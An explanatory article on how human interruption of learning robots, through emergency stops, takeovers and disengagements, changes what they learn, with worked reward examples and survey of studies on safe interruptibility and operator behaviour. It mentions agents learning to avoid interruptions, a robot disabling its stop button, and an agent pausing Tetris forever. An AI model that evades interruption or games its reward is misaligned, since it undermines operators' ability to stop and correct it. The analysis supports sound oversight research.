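# Operator interruption as oversight of robots: how the rule for interrupting shapes what a robot learns

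## What it means to interrupt a learning robot

Many autonomous robots work under the supervision of a person who steps in when they do not perform well enough, either by halting them or by taking the controls for a while. Manufacturers test driverless cars this way, and laboratories use the same method to train robot arms. The arrangement is easy to set up because the person only has to recognise trouble, not describe good behaviour in advance. But many of these robots also learn from experience, including interruptions. If an operator often stops a robot on one route, it may learn to take another, whether or not the operator wanted that.

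In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) simulated a typical supervision job, in which an operator at a laptop watches a tracked robot explore an unknown tunnel. The screen shows the map the robot is building, its planned path, its camera feed and a panel with an emergency stop. In one scenario the robot hesitates at an intersection, explores a U-turn and gets stuck at a dead end. It might still free itself, so the operator has to decide whether to wait or to click a point on the map for the robot to drive to instead. The study used ten seconds of being stuck as its reference moment for stepping in, but the tunnel doesn't determine that number, and a more patient person would pick a larger one. The simulated robot was replaying a recorded run, so the operator's choice could not change how it behaved the next time, as it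 could with a learning robot.

### Stopping, taking over, disengaging

An *interruption* is a human act that stops a robot's autonomous behaviour or replaces it for a time. Robotics papers mostly say "intervention".

The bluntest kind of interruption is the *emergency stop*, which halts the robot without showing it a better course. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for such stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that it override the machine's other functions, and that it hold until a person resets it. The standard also calls for a design that lets a person decide whether to press without having to consider the effects. On an ordinary machine those effects are physical. A magnetic chuck, for example, may have to keep its grip after everything else has stopped. Stopping a learning robot can also change how it behaves later. If the operator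 has to consider that before pressing, the emergency stop no longer fully serves its purpose.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) use the emergency stop as the simplest case of learning from supervision. In their procedure, the supervisor may stop the robot as it acts, which ends the run. For each step, the robot's record includes one extra bit for whether the supervisor stopped it. A stop marks the behaviour as unacceptable but doesn't indicate what the robot should have done instead.

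In a *takeover with correction*, the person also performs the next part of the task. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) had people monitor a robot doing manipulation tasks and take control remotely when it was performing poorly or about to. Their system labels every step by who was in control, so it records both the correction and when the person stopped trusting the robot. The system treats the correction as a good example to imitate and the robot's own steps just before it as poor ones.

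*Disengagement* is the word for vehicles and mobile robots, where it means switching the autonomy off. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, apply it to any time a human monitor does so. Their monitor followed a small wheeled robot along sidewalks with a remote control. When it hit something, or strayed into the street or a driveway, the monitor switched off its autonomy, steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched the autonomy on again. Over 17.4 km they logged 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. The steering back is a takeover in the plain sense, but LaND learns to predict disengagements and does not copy the steering. For learning purposes, then, it is close to an emergency stop. (In the ISO standard the same word means unlatching the stop button, which is nearly the opposite.)

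California's vehicle-testing rules show how many kinds of event can count as an interruption. The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, used to require every manufacturer testing autonomous cars to submit a yearly summary of disengagements, stating whether a test driver, a remote operator, a passenger or the technology itself had initiated each one. As written, the rule covered only technical failures and cases where safety required a deactivation. But according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it had also captured precautionary and routine interventions and yielded no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, covers a test driver's takeover only when it responds to a system failure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize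 Trucks and Transit* (2026) dates the approval of the new rules to 28 April 2026. The department's complaint also applies to robots that learn from interruptions, because interruptions reflect the caution of the person watching as well as the quality of the machine.

### Rewards, returns and Q-values

Most research on the effects of interruption concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the robot is in some *state* s, say its position on the sidewalk and what its camera shows, and takes an *action* a, such as turning left. Its *policy* π is its rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. After each action it receives a *reward* r, a number that its designers chose to express how well the task is going.

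Reinforcement learning aims at the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. With γ = 0.99, it adds about 0.90. Delaying a reward therefore reduces how much it adds to the return, and an operator causes such a delay by carrying the robot back to the start.

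The *Q-value* Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. An action's Q-value therefore depends on what the robot does afterwards, and an operator who keeps interrupting changes that.

A learning algorithm can estimate Q-values for the best policy available, or for the policy the robot is actually following. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, compare two standard algorithms that differ on just this point. After every step, both move their estimate of Q(s,a) some way towards a target, where s′ is the state the robot has just reached and a′ an action there:

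Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′,a′), taking the best action a′

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′,a′), taking the action a′ that the robot really performs next

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the best next action is worth 10. An operator makes the robot take an action worth only 2 on half of its visits to that state, and the robot picks the best action on the rest. With γ = 0.9, the first action's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 under Q-learning and 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 2) = 5.4 under Sarsa. If the robot has an alternative worth 7, it takes the first action under Q-learning and the alternative under Sarsa, even though the reward and the operator are the same. Q-learning is called *off-policy* because it can learn about the best policy while the robot follows a different one, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy*.

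### When the person steps in, and what happens then

Pronovost and colleagues define the *interruption rule*, written φ(s,a), as the probability that the operator interrupts when the robot takes action a in state s. A strict monitor of the sidewalk robot might have φ = 1 for any action that puts a wheel over the kerb and φ = 0 for everything else. A distracted monitor might interrupt with a probability of only 0.7 at the kerb, and a nervous one might already interrupt with a probability of 0.3 when the robot is a metre away from it. The rule describes what the operator does, whether or not it has been written down.

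The *takeover behaviour* is what the robot does while the interruption lasts. It may stand still, back away, or follow the person's hand on a joystick. A person can have a good rule for interrupting and a poor takeover behaviour. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. The timing shows that something must have gone wrong in the seconds before, but the braking itself is bad to imitate, because a better driver would never have needed it. The paper's simulated experts therefore have one part that judges the robot's actions and another that acts, and the judge may be much better than the actor. This seems right for most people watching a robot put a peg into a hole, who can see it going wrong even if they couldn't do it properly themselves.

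Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, make the same split and write the joint behaviour of person and robot as a mixture. Slightly simplified, the probability of action a is

g · π_h(a) + (1 − g) · π(a)

where g is the probability that the person steps in, π_h is the policy the person follows once in control, and π is the robot's own policy. A change in g alters how often the robot gets to carry out its own choices. A change in π_h alters what fills the gaps.

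Their g depends on recent history as well as the present state and action. They had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. The difference was that people stepped in after progress had stalled or gone backwards. This is why g includes history, and it counts against φ(s,a) as a literal description of people. In principle, φ(s,a) can be repaired by counting the last few seconds as part of the state, but the robot then has a bigger state to learn about. Pronovost and colleagues keep the simple form for their mathematics and include complications such as human reaction delay in their experiments.

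The term "interruption policy" has two meanings. Some writers use it for the rule for when to step in. Orseau and Armstrong use it for the takeover behaviour, such as a routine that makes the robot step away from a cliff. Luo and colleagues and Pronovost and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the rule an intervention strategy.

Orseau and Armstrong also use an "interruption initiation function". Together with a second quantity, θ, it sets the probability that the robot switches to the takeover behaviour once someone has pressed the button. Both are part of the robot's own programming. The function sounds similar to φ, but φ describes how likely a human is to press the button, which Orseau and Armstrong do not model.

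### Outside event or evidence about the task

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should learn anything from an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong hold that it should not. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, since carrying matters more. But it rains half of the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. If we ignore travel time, the shutdowns reduce the average reward for carrying to ½ × 1 = 0.5. The robot therefore gets more reward by staying inside and sorting, although its owner still wants the boxes carried in.

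According to Orseau and Armstrong, the robot has treated the shutdowns as part of the task when they are "external to the task". It should learn to act as if no one would ever interrupt it again. They call a precise version of this property safe interruptibility. They also consider a worse case, in which a robot that expects reward from what it is doing learns to disable the button.

The argument depends on the programmed reward being correct, which Orseau and Armstrong state as an assumption. Even with a correct reward, an operator needs a stop button, because a robot that is still learning makes mistakes, and some of them will break something before the reward has trained them away. Interrupting the robot prevents the damage while it learns from the reward. But a correct reward is a lot to assume. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid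 losing. If a robot with a reward like that disregards every interruption, it will go back to pausing as soon as the operator stops interrupting.

The opposite view starts from robots that have no reliable reward. In one task, Luo and colleagues had a robot arm unfold a piece of cloth. It is very hard to write a program that scores this, but a person watching can tell when it is going badly. So they supply no task reward and penalize the robot for interruptions instead. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that disengagements specify the task implicitly, so a robot that learns to avoid them will end up doing what its monitor wants. Pronovost and colleagues also treat the true reward as unknown, but they doubt that avoiding interruptions is always enough to specify the task.

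On this view, the robot can learn without a programmed reward, but the operator has to interrupt at the right times. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert is more likely to step in when the robot takes a bad action. The expert's corrections may be clumsy, as long as the interruptions don't depend too much on things like the weather.

In the warehouse example, the two views lead to opposite behavior. If the shutdowns are an outside event, the robot should keep going out, but if they are evidence, it should stay in, or at least do so when its sensors detect rain. Either could be what the owner wants. Perhaps water ruins the motors and the designers forgot to include that in the reward, in which case the robot should learn to avoid rain. Or perhaps the person was following an insurance rule that lapses next month, in which case it shouldn't. The robot's record of the shutdown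 is the same either way, so someone who knows why the person stepped in, or is willing to guess, has to decide how far to trust the reward.

Some designs combine a programmed task reward with a penalty based on interruptions. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots in dexterous manipulation, uses a sparse reward that gives no signal in the run-up to an interruption, so it adds a penalty to the last few steps before the operator intervenes. The penalty is largest on the final step and smaller on earlier ones, where it is less certain that the robot's actions led to the interruption. The method scales the penalty so that it does not overwhelm the reward for success, and applies it only to the first few interruptions in each run. This assumes that the reward correctly defines finishing the task and that the timing of interruptions can provide the feedback missing before then. The larger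 the penalty, the further an operator's habits can pull the robot from the behaviour the reward alone would favour.

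## When operators interrupt, and how much they differ

How much an operator can distort what a robot learns depends on when the operator tends to interrupt. Researchers who simulate operators have to specify this as a rule, but their rules are quite different and few are based on observing people. Studies that observe people find that operators differ in when they interrupt, but it is hard to tell whether that is because they want different things or because they know different things about the robot.

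### Rules for stepping in

The simplest rule is a time limit. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used one in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, in tests with Spot, a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site. If the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, it counted as stuck. This triggered an alert and the person watching decided whether to help, though an operator with a stopwatch could apply the rule directly. The rule is easy to state and check, but it misses a robot that keeps moving without getting anywhere, so the researchers added a second alert for when the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. The time limit also counts a robot as stuck even if it would have freed itself a second later.

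Under a Q-value gap rule, the operator compares the robot's action with the best one available and steps in if the difference is too large. Pronovost and colleagues write it as

φ(s,a) = 1 if Q\*(s,a\*) − Q\*(s,a) > B, and 0 otherwise

where a\* is the best action in state s and Q\* is the Q-value when the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. They tried it in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small craft has to land on a pad, with B set to 5, 3 and 1. Suppose the best thruster setting is worth 120 and the robot picks one worth 116. The gap is 4, so operators with B = 1 or B = 3 interrupt, and an operator with B = 5 lets it pass. B is the amount of imperfection an operator will accept in a single action.

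Luo and colleagues use a less exact version. Their simulated expert interrupts with a probability of about 0.95 when the gap is above the threshold and about 0.05 when it is below. Taken literally, this means the expert interrupts even a flawless robot about once every 20 steps. They also measure the gap differently, comparing the robot's action with the one the expert would have taken, which may not be the best one. An expert who would have acted clumsily at that point therefore lets more of the robot's mistakes through.

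Both versions of the gap rule treat each action on its own. If a robot throws away 0.9 on every step, an operator with B = 1 never interrupts, however long this goes on. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, deal with this by adding up errors over a window of recent steps. Their operator privately assigns a cost c to each action and interrupts at step t if

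c(s₍t−w₎, a₍t−w₎) + … + c(s₍t₎, a₍t₎) > α

where w is the length of the window and α is the tolerance. Take a car that drifts slowly out of its lane, at a cost of 0.1 per step, with w = 30. An operator with α = 1 steps in at the eleventh step and one with α = 2 at the twenty-first. An operator with α = 4 never does, because the window holds 31 steps and the total cannot exceed 3.1. A single terrible action can still pass the tolerance at once.

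People can't report sums like these, so Zhu and colleagues asked their human experts to choose from four levels after each interruption. Level 1 is a slight slowdown or a small deviation. At level 2, the car would crash within ten steps, has slowed down badly or has missed a clear opportunity. At level 3, only immediate action can save it, and at level 4, it has crashed or the person has taken over too late. The chosen level records how bad things were when the person stepped in, which may be worse than the person was willing to tolerate. Zhu and colleagues say an attentive expert has a low α and a distracted one has a high α, so α reflects both patience and attention.

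Some operators interrupt only in dangerous states. Pronovost and colleagues modelled this in Lunar Lander by recording the flights of a well-trained policy and marking off conditions that the policy never enters, such as descending fast close to the ground. φ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 everywhere else, whatever the lander does. They also modelled an overcautious operator by using regions that overlapped with the good flights, so that even a sound landing could trigger an interruption.

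A real operator may well combine these rules. A safety driver could have almost no tolerance near a pedestrian crossing but, on an empty road, wait to interrupt until the car has blocked a lane for half a minute.

### Novices and experts in the tunnel

The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues shows how much operators can differ when they all see the same thing. The researchers recruited 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Based on a survey, they classed 11 as novices, with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations; 11 as intermediates, who knew something about robotics but were new to this simulator; and 5 as experienced. Everyone supervised the same four recorded runs, each in a different tunnel. They could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to, and the simulation then stopped.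 The researchers later ran it forward from that point to measure how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

Novices interrupted earlier than intermediate operators (p = 0.0016) and experienced operators (p = 0.0028), and their timing varied less. The other two groups gave the robot more time to recover and interrupted closer to the points where the designers had made it fail.

| Measure | Effect of expertise | Effect of tunnel |
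|---|---|---|
| When the operator stepped in | F(2,96) = 5.35, p = 0.006, η² = 0.10 | F(3,96) = 14.60, p < 0.001, η² = 0.31 |
| Where the operator put the waypoint | F(2,96) = 3.40, p = 0.037, η² = 0.07 | F(3,96) = 35.97, p < 0.001, η² = 0.27 |
| Area the robot then explored | F(3,96) = 2.97, p = 0.036, η² = 0.09 | F(3,96) = 38.42, p < 0.001, η² = 0.55 |

F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the groups did not really differ. η² here means partial η², the share of the variation associated with one factor after excluding the variation associated with the other factors. For the explored area, the robot on its own is a fourth group.

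Expertise accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing, and the tunnel for about three times as much. The gap between the groups was much the same in every tunnel (for the interaction, F(6,96) = 0.40, p = 0.88). These p-values are probably too small. The 96 error degrees of freedom treat all 108 runs as independent, but each person supplied four runs, and someone who interrupts early in one tunnel is likely to do so in the next. The usual test of expertise would be based on the differences between the 27 people. The waypoint row also contains an inconsistency, because an F of 35.97 should correspond to an η² of about 0.53.

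The operators' explanations fit several of the formal rules. One intermediate operator used a time limit, waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Novices mostly cited obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped, was close to a wall or was returning to areas it had already covered. Experienced operators cited inefficiency more often. One stepped in to save time, but afterwards thought the robot would probably have corrected itself if the operator had "been more patient". A novice who regretted waiting in the first tunnel acted at the first sign of continued difficulty in the second, so one operator's rule can change between runs.

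The novices stepped in early, but the robot then explored about as much as it did with no help (p = 0.13). It explored more with intermediate or experienced operators than it did with novices or alone. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake there until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few people noticed.

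The researchers acknowledge that five experienced operators are very few. Operators could also intervene only once per run, which may have affected their timing, because an operator who understands how the robot fails has a reason to save the only waypoint for a real failure. The study shows that operators with different backgrounds would give a learning robot different interruptions, but no robot learned during the study, so it doesn't show how those interruptions would affect what a robot learns.

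### When progress stalls

In the human study behind Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, to supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The participants watched the arm from two camera angles and could take over with a 3D mouse. They supervised about 2,000 trajectories, or some 200,000 steps, and controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

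To measure how the robot was getting on, the researchers first trained a strong reference policy for each task. From it they estimated V\*(s), the return a robot can expect from state s if it acts well from then on. V\* rises as the robot gets closer to finishing, so

V\*(s₍t₎) − V\*(s₍t−k₎)

measures its progress over the last k steps. The tendency to step in after progress had stalled showed up in this figure for every participant and every task. The researchers turned it into a rule of their own, in which the operator is likely to interrupt when progress falls below a threshold and unlikely to otherwise.

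They then tested the rule on held-out human data. When it predicted an interruption, a person stepped in 17.5% of the time, and it caught 60.6% of all interruptions. A Q-value gap rule got 11.4% and 44.9%, and random guessing at the rate people interrupted got 8.4% on both. Progress is clearly the better predictor, but most of the interruptions it predicted never happened, so it leaves unexplained most of what makes a person step in at one moment rather than another. Part of the reason may be that the researchers fitted a single threshold and a single k to all participants and tasks, which ignores differences between people.

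The progress rule did better as a guide for choosing between learning methods. In a second study, four people supervised robots that were learning by six methods. When simulated operators followed the progress rule, the order of the methods by final success was exactly the same as with the real people. Neither the gap rule nor random interruption matched that order as well.

According to the paper, the participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the finding partly reflects the instructions rather than the participants' own habit.

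The corrections themselves were poor. The human action had a higher Q-value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. On average, a correcting action left the robot with 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations that people gave separately. In 30.1% of the takeover segments, the robot ended up further from the goal than it began. Some of this may be an artefact of the reference policy, since a policy that learned to grasp an object from the right can give a low score to a person who grasps it from the left. Teegavarapu and colleagues mention such differences in strategy.

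Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a bonus to the value of the corrected actions so that the robot explores them more, but keeps the bonus out of the values of the steps that led up to the takeover.

### Attention, trust and time pressure

Most of the 27 people in the tunnel study said they would rather the robot asked for help than have to spot trouble themselves. In the later study by Jiang and colleagues, 20 people, mainly novices, supervised a real Spot robot that could ask for help. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules like the 12-second limit, and one with alerts from a policy that had learned when help was likely to be useful. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had correctly labelled objects in its camera images.

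Participants found it hard to divide their attention between the two jobs, and said the alerts helped most when they were busy with the images. Their scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 51.5 without alerts to 43.8 with the fixed rules and 39.5 with the learned policy. The area explored rose from 569 to 596 and then 678 square metres. These results fit the idea that a busy operator notices trouble late, but they don't test it directly, because the study timed recovery from the moment of an alert and has no comparable figure for how late people were without alerts.

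There is little evidence for the popular explanation that operators wait because they trust the robot. Zhu and colleagues expect operators to become more tolerant as the robot improves, because they trust it to recover from small errors. They built this assumption into their experiments by raising the target tolerance over time, so the experiments can't confirm it. They noticed that their experts sometimes waited to see whether a car would recover and sometimes failed to react in time, but they give no counts. In the Spot study, trust scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds of session (p = 0.33), and the researchers did not test whether people who trusted the robot more also waited longer.

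The time available to decide also matters. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) put drivers in a simulator where an automated car suggested what to do, such as whether to swerve to avoid a collision. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers came close to the choices that were best by people's own ratings of the gains and losses. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding the collision whatever the car suggested. Responding to a suggestion is different from deciding unprompted to take over, but if the result also applies to interruptions, the same person would interrupt a fast robot more cautiously than a slow one.

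A robot's errors can also change the kind of response people choose. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), participants watched videos of a robot arm making salad, including one where it added dishwasher pods. They spent longer on their feedback after an error. Participants who had to choose between rating the robot and telling it what to do more often told it what to do after an error and more often rated it after a success. They couldn't interrupt the videos, but if operators had the same preference in live supervision, they would more often take over and correct the robot and less often just stop it.

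Fatigue is the cause with the least evidence. Huang and colleagues list it among the things that might change how people teach, but they studied errors instead. Ten-minute sessions like those with Spot are too short to reveal much fatigue.

### Preference, skill and knowledge of the robot

Two operators who step in at different moments may want different things. They may also want the same thing and have different beliefs about the robot. Suppose a robot is stuck, and the operator only wants to lose as little time as possible. Helping it takes 20 seconds. The alternative is to wait for 10 seconds and help only if it is still stuck. If p is the probability that it frees itself in that time, waiting costs on average

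10 + 20(1 − p) seconds

The expected loss from waiting is less than 20 seconds when p, the chance that the robot frees itself, is above one half. Two operators with identical preferences can therefore act differently if their estimates of p differ. An operator who has seen the robot free itself four times out of five expects to lose 14 seconds by waiting, and so waits. A newcomer who puts the chance at one in five expects to lose 26 seconds, and so steps in.

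Operators who agree about the robot can still differ in preference. If two operators both put p at 0.4, waiting loses 22 seconds on average, so the one who counts only lost time steps in. The other dislikes breaking off from other work and treats helping as equivalent to losing 35 seconds. For this operator, waiting is equivalent to losing 10 + 35 × 0.6 = 31 seconds on average, which is less than 35, so this operator lets the robot try.

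Greater skill at helping should make operators step in sooner, because someone who can free the robot in 10 seconds has nothing to gain by waiting, unless the robot is certain to free itself. In the tunnel study, the experienced operators got more out of their waypoints than the novices did but stepped in later, so skill alone doesn't explain their timing. Jiang and colleagues attribute the later timing to familiarity with the robot. That seems the most likely explanation, although the limit of one waypoint per run could have produced some of the same pattern.

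Operators' confidence ratings are little help in distinguishing these causes, because a novice who interrupts too early out of ignorance can be as confident as an expert with good reason to act. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in the tunnel study, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators 6.8, while intermediates averaged only 4.2.

Why an operator interrupts matters for a learning robot. If the operator prefers speed, a robot that learns to hurry is doing what its user wants. If the operator doesn't know that the robot can back out of a dead end, the same interruptions discourage a manoeuvre that works. Researchers can separate these causes with a simulated operator. In the model used by Luo and colleagues, for instance, they can change how readily the expert interrupts without changing the expert's judgement or skill. With people, researchers see only the combined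 result. In *MILE*, which uses a probit model of the decision to intervene, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) gave users of a real robot no instructions on how often to intervene, and the users did so around 30 to 40% of the time. That figure could reflect high standards, doubts about the robot or both. An experiment could separate them by giving some operators an explicit time limit and telling others how often the robot recovers by itself. If the second group's timing moved towards that of the experts, lack of knowledge would explain much of the difference.

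## How a time limit or an error tolerance changes which behaviour pays

In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, shutdowns in the rain cut the average reward for fetching a box from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting indoors. If the operator stops a share q of the trips, fetching earns 1 − q on average, so sorting earns more once q exceeds 40%. If the operator tolerates drizzle and stops only 30% of the trips, fetching earns 0.7 and the robot keeps going out. The intervention "inherently modifies the task", as Orseau and Armstrong put it, even though the programmed reward stays the same.

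These figures are per job, and the example would not work if reward were measured per time step. In the paper's diagram, going outside is a separate step with no reward, so fetching a box takes two steps and averages 0.5 per step even in dry weather. By that measure the robot should always stay in and sort, whether or not anyone interrupts it. The text compares jobs, as the argument requires, but the choice between measuring per job and per time step matters whenever one behaviour is slower than another, as careful work usually is.

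### Two operators and three ways of keeping score

In an invented example, a robot has one job to do in a 120-second episode. It can work carefully, which takes 50 seconds and carries a 2% chance of an error, or quickly, which takes 20 seconds and carries a 20% chance. It can also stand still until the episode ends. Operator P tolerates errors but stops the robot if it hasn't finished after 40 seconds. Operator E has no time limit and stops the robot at the first error. A stop ends the episode. If nobody stops the robot, a job with an error still counts as finished. There is no discounting.

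What the robot learns depends on the operator and on how its learning algorithm keeps score:

| What counts | Operator | Careful | Quick | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a finished job, 0 for an interrupted one | P | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| | E | **0.98** | 0.80 | 0 |
| −1 for an interruption, nothing else | P | −1 | **0** | −1 |
| | E | −0.02 | −0.20 | **0** |
| 1 for a finished job, interruptions left out | P or E | **1** | **1** | 0 |

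When the robot gets a reward of 1 for a finished job and 0 for an interrupted one, it learns to meet the standard of whoever is watching. It works carefully with E, but with P it works quickly and makes ten times as many errors, which P may not have expected. Perhaps P tolerated errors only because a careful robot rarely made any.

P's 40-second limit is also cruder than the behaviour Teegavarapu and colleagues observed, where people stepped in after progress had stalled. An operator like that would stop a robot that stands still but might leave a slow, steady one alone. Careful and quick work would then both earn 1, which would remove the fixed limit's penalty on careful work and the pressure to hurry.

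When each interruption gives a reward of −1 and nothing else counts, E's robot does best by standing still, because a robot that does nothing makes no errors. Luo and colleagues use this reward, giving −1 to the step before an interruption and 0 to every other step. However, they assume an operator who is more likely to interrupt bad actions, and standing idle is a bad action if there is a job to do. E breaks that assumption by interrupting only mistakes made while working. Pronovost and colleagues got a similar result in Lunar Lander with a simulated operator who interrupted only fast descents near the ground. A lander trained purely to avoid interruptions learned to stay away from the ground.

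A reward for finishing removes this problem. Suppose a finished job earns 1 and an interruption subtracts λ, roughly as in *Res-HIL* but without spreading the penalty over several steps. Under E, careful work is then worth 0.98 − 0.02λ, which beats standing still for any λ below 49. The reward doesn't help the careful robot under P, which earns −λ while the quick one earns 1.

### Leaving interruptions out

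In the table's last row, the algorithm values each behaviour as if nobody would interrupt the robot. Careful and quick work both earn 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either, and its choice reflects neither E's concern about errors nor P's concern about time. This is a fault only because the reward ignores errors. If a job earned 1 only when it was free of errors, careful work would be worth 0.98 and quick work 0.80 under either operator, and the robot would work carefully even with P watching. Orseau and Armstrong have this case in mind when they assume a correct reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some common algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid them.

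Deleting every interrupted episode from the robot's records does not have the same effect. Suppose the reward counts only error-free jobs and E supervises. E stops every job that goes wrong, so only successes remain in the records, and both ways of working appear to be worth 1 instead of 0.98 and 0.80. With P, no careful episodes remain, so the robot has no data from which to learn what careful work is worth.

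Deleting interrupted episodes can even make the worse action look better. In *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, a robot chooses between action a, worth γ/3, and action b, worth γ/2. Action a leads to a state from which the robot may reach either a good outcome worth 2/3 or a bad state where the operator always interrupts. With the interrupted episodes deleted, the good outcome seems certain, and a appears to be worth 2γ/3. The robot therefore switches to a, which also makes interruptions more likely. More data doesn't correct the error, which can persist even if the operator occasionally doesn't interrupt in the bad state.

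### An operator who is nearly always patient

Most operators presumably care about both speed and errors. Suppose one stops the robot at every error and also stops overlong jobs, but only with probability p. With 1 for a finished job and 0 for an interrupted one, careful work is worth

0.98 × (1 − p)

and quick work is still worth 0.80. The two are equal at p = 1 − 0.80/0.98, or about 18%. An operator who lets four out of five slow jobs run to the end, and never lets an error pass, still ends up with a robot that makes an error on one job in five.

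The change is also abrupt. When p rises from 0.18 to 0.19, the value of careful work falls from 0.804 to 0.794, and the robot switches from working carefully to rushing. Its error rate rises from 2% to 20%, although nobody watching the operator would notice the change in p.

If only interruptions count, careful work is never the best choice. It earns −(0.02 + 0.98p), where p is the chance that the operator loses patience. Standing still risks only that loss of patience, so it earns −p, which is slightly better for every p below 1. Once p passes 20%, quick work beats both, so as the operator becomes less patient, the robot switches directly from standing still to doing the job quickly and badly.

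### The rule as an unwritten part of the reward

In all these cases, the programmer has written one reward, but the robot is learning from another that includes the operator's interruption rule. The simplest case is a penalty for each interruption. Pronovost and colleagues point out that if each interruption gives a reward of −1, the expected reward for taking action a in state s is −φ(s,a), the negative of the interruption rule.

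Without a penalty, the rule acts through the reward that the robot fails to collect. If a job takes n steps and earns R at the end, and the operator interrupts at step t with probability φ₍t₎, the job is worth

R × (1 − φ₍1₎) × (1 − φ₍2₎) × … × (1 − φ₍n₎)

Even interruptions that have nothing to do with the robot favour short jobs, because each extra step multiplies a job's value by the chance of getting through that step uninterrupted. Suppose operator E also breaks off any job with a 1% chance each second, because the phone rings or someone needs the room. Careful work is then worth 0.98 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.59 and quick work 0.80 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.65, so the robot works quickly even though E doesn't mind waiting.

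Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, build on this connection. A constant chance of being stopped has the same effect as a discount factor, since both reduce the value of later reward by a fixed proportion per step. In their model the chance isn't constant. An observer privately adds up costs as the run goes on and stops it at step h with probability

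ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c₍h₎ − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

With b = 4, the chance of being stopped at each step is about 2% for a robot with no accumulated costs and 50% for one whose costs total 4. A stopped robot receives no penalty, but it earns no further reward.

They tested this in a driving game that rewards overtaking. The simulated passenger dislikes the coins scattered on the road, which the reward never mentions, and becomes more likely to end the ride as the car collects them. An algorithm that ignored the stops earned an average of 5.3, and adding a fixed penalty for each stop raised this only to 5.9. An algorithm that estimated what the passenger disliked, and discounted later reward according to the chance of being stopped, earned 8.7. The researchers then asked five people to mark the moments of "continual discomfort" at which they would end the ride, and trained a simulated passenger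 on the 512 examples. With this passenger, the three algorithms earned 4.9, 7.4 and 8.3. The scores measure the reward the car collected, not the passengers' comfort. Still, the car could earn more by estimating what the passenger objected to, even though it could observe only when the rides ended.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Pronovost and colleagues set the reward for interruptions to zero. They started with a lander whose policy was copied from demonstrations, and used a method that favours staying close to that policy. With no other reward, the lander should have kept flying as before. But the algorithm treated each interruption as a true end of the run, after which the lander could receive no more reward, so it learned to avoid interruptions and its success rate collapsed.

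Their remedy changes a single term. Let e be 1 if the operator interrupted and 0 otherwise, and let V(s′) be the estimated value of the state in which the lander was stopped. The target for the learning update at an interruption is

−e if the algorithm treats the stop as a true end

−e + γV(s′) if it counts what the lander could still have earned

With the second target, the run still stops, but the calculation includes the lander's future reward, so any penalty is one the designers chose. Programmers can easily get this wrong without noticing, because it depends on how the software labels the last step of a run.

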